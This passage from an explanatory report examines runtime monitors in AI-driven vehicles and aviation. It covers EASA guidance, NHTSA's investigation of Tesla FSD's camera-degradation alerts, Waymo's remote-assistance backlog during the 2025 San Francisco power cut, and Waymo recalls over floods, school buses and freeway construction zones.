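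In aviation, EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists a human or works alongside one. Under it, applicants should include a way to check during operation that the component's inputs stay within their specified limits, in range and distribution, and to indicate any deviation. That calls for something like the ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor in the runway-detection experiment. A similar objective covers the component's outputs. In November 2025, EASA formally proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07). Neither the guidance nor the proposal is binding.

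EASA's guidance sets no general miss or false-alarm rate for these monitors. The certification rules for large aeroplanes limit catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours, and an applicant would have to work out the monitor's allowable miss rate from that limit.

These rules set numerical requirements for handover time, braking and the safety of the whole vehicle. For the monitor, they mostly require a capability without setting limits on the monitor's error rates, and rely on the manufacturer for evidence of those rates.

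### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and do not need government approval before selling them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects afterwards. One investigation concerns a runtime monitor in more than 3 million cars.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver assistance system, so the driver must supervise it at all times and the 10-second rule does not apply. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view becomes too poor.

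NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to its opening summary (NHTSA, 2026). An engineering analysis is not a finding, so the defect in the monitor is still only alleged.

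In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Both count as misses. It found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. There may be others, because Tesla reported gaps in its data that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

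Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company said that a new way of processing the camera signal, "direct photon counting", eliminates glare. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced it or which cars had it.

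Public documents do not show whether the cameras could have detected the dangerous conditions. A camera that faces the sun may not show the car ahead, but a washed-out picture is a warning sign, as the taped lens was on DLR's drone. If Tesla's estimate is right, a better monitor could have used the same cameras to give a warning in up to three of the crashes. In the other six, the necessary information may have been missing, or the monitor may have failed to use it in time. The conditions were also not clearly outside the written domain. NHTSA quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether such statements are accurate.

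That question is part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026 that gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. Much of the letter concerns quantities that researchers use to judge a monitor. For two versions of the detector, NHTSA asks for the alarm threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

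In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking, and whether those changes caused more misses. It also asks why a 2024 update turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are more likely to overlook correct warnings.

None of these error rates is public. Tesla can request confidential treatment for its answers, so they may stay that way.

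### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo driverless taxis stopped in intersections with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended service until the next day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a remote employee's confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo says it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

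At least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

In January 2026, Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" but did not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). More figures came out at later public hearings. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* gives 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*,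 a summary of Fast Company's reporting, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer and says that people had to move about 60 cars by hand.

The cars had observed the condition, and it was within the domain Waymo had designed them to handle. The fallback, help from remote employees, failed. About 70 of these employees were on duty at any time for the whole fleet, which then had more than 2,500 cars. If each request took two minutes to answer, 70 people could answer 35 a minute. If 50 requests arrived each minute, the queue would grow by 15 a minute. After 20 minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take nearly 9 minutes to reach an employee.

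Asking for confirmation causes little delay when an employee is free, so a cautious threshold makes sense on an ordinary day. During a power cut, many cars ask at once, and each request makes the others wait longer. A designer who applies the cost rule to one car at a time will therefore set the threshold too low for a fleet that shares a fallback. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

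The backlog may not be the only cause. CBS News reports that the mobile network also failed, which cut the cars off from the company. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one.

Waymo has responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but some of the requests it prevents may have been justified. Waymo has not published how many requests the cars made that day or how many were unnecessary. The 7,000 crossings and 1,600 stops don't give a false-alarm rate, because some crossings may have followed a confirmation and some stops may have had other causes.

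### Floods, school buses and roadworks

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo describes the incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The car had no rule requiring it to stop when it detected such water, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

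WFTV's *Software flaw causes Waymo vehicles to misidentify floodwater as road* (2026), a local news report, says the software might mistake floodwater for asphalt. That would be a failure to recognise the condition, but the recall filing does not support that explanation. The report also quotes a passenger in Atlanta who alleges that her car drove into water twice on one trip without slowing as much as she expected. Her account could describe either kind of failure.

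As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its written operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the incident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This is a simple ODD monitor, and it works only if the forecast and the map identify the right roads. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

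In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and their stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 and reported no collisions. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the correction was fully installed, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. School buses are a normal part of city traffic, and their lights and stop arms are designed to be noticed, so a stopped bus was observable in principle and hardly outside the cars' operating domain. The public accounts don't make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and drove on.

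The same uncertainty applies to roadworks. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. More encounters with construction zones followed on Highway 101. By 17 November, California had ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The state imposed this limit on Waymo's operating domain, whereas Waymo had narrowed the domain itself after the flood.
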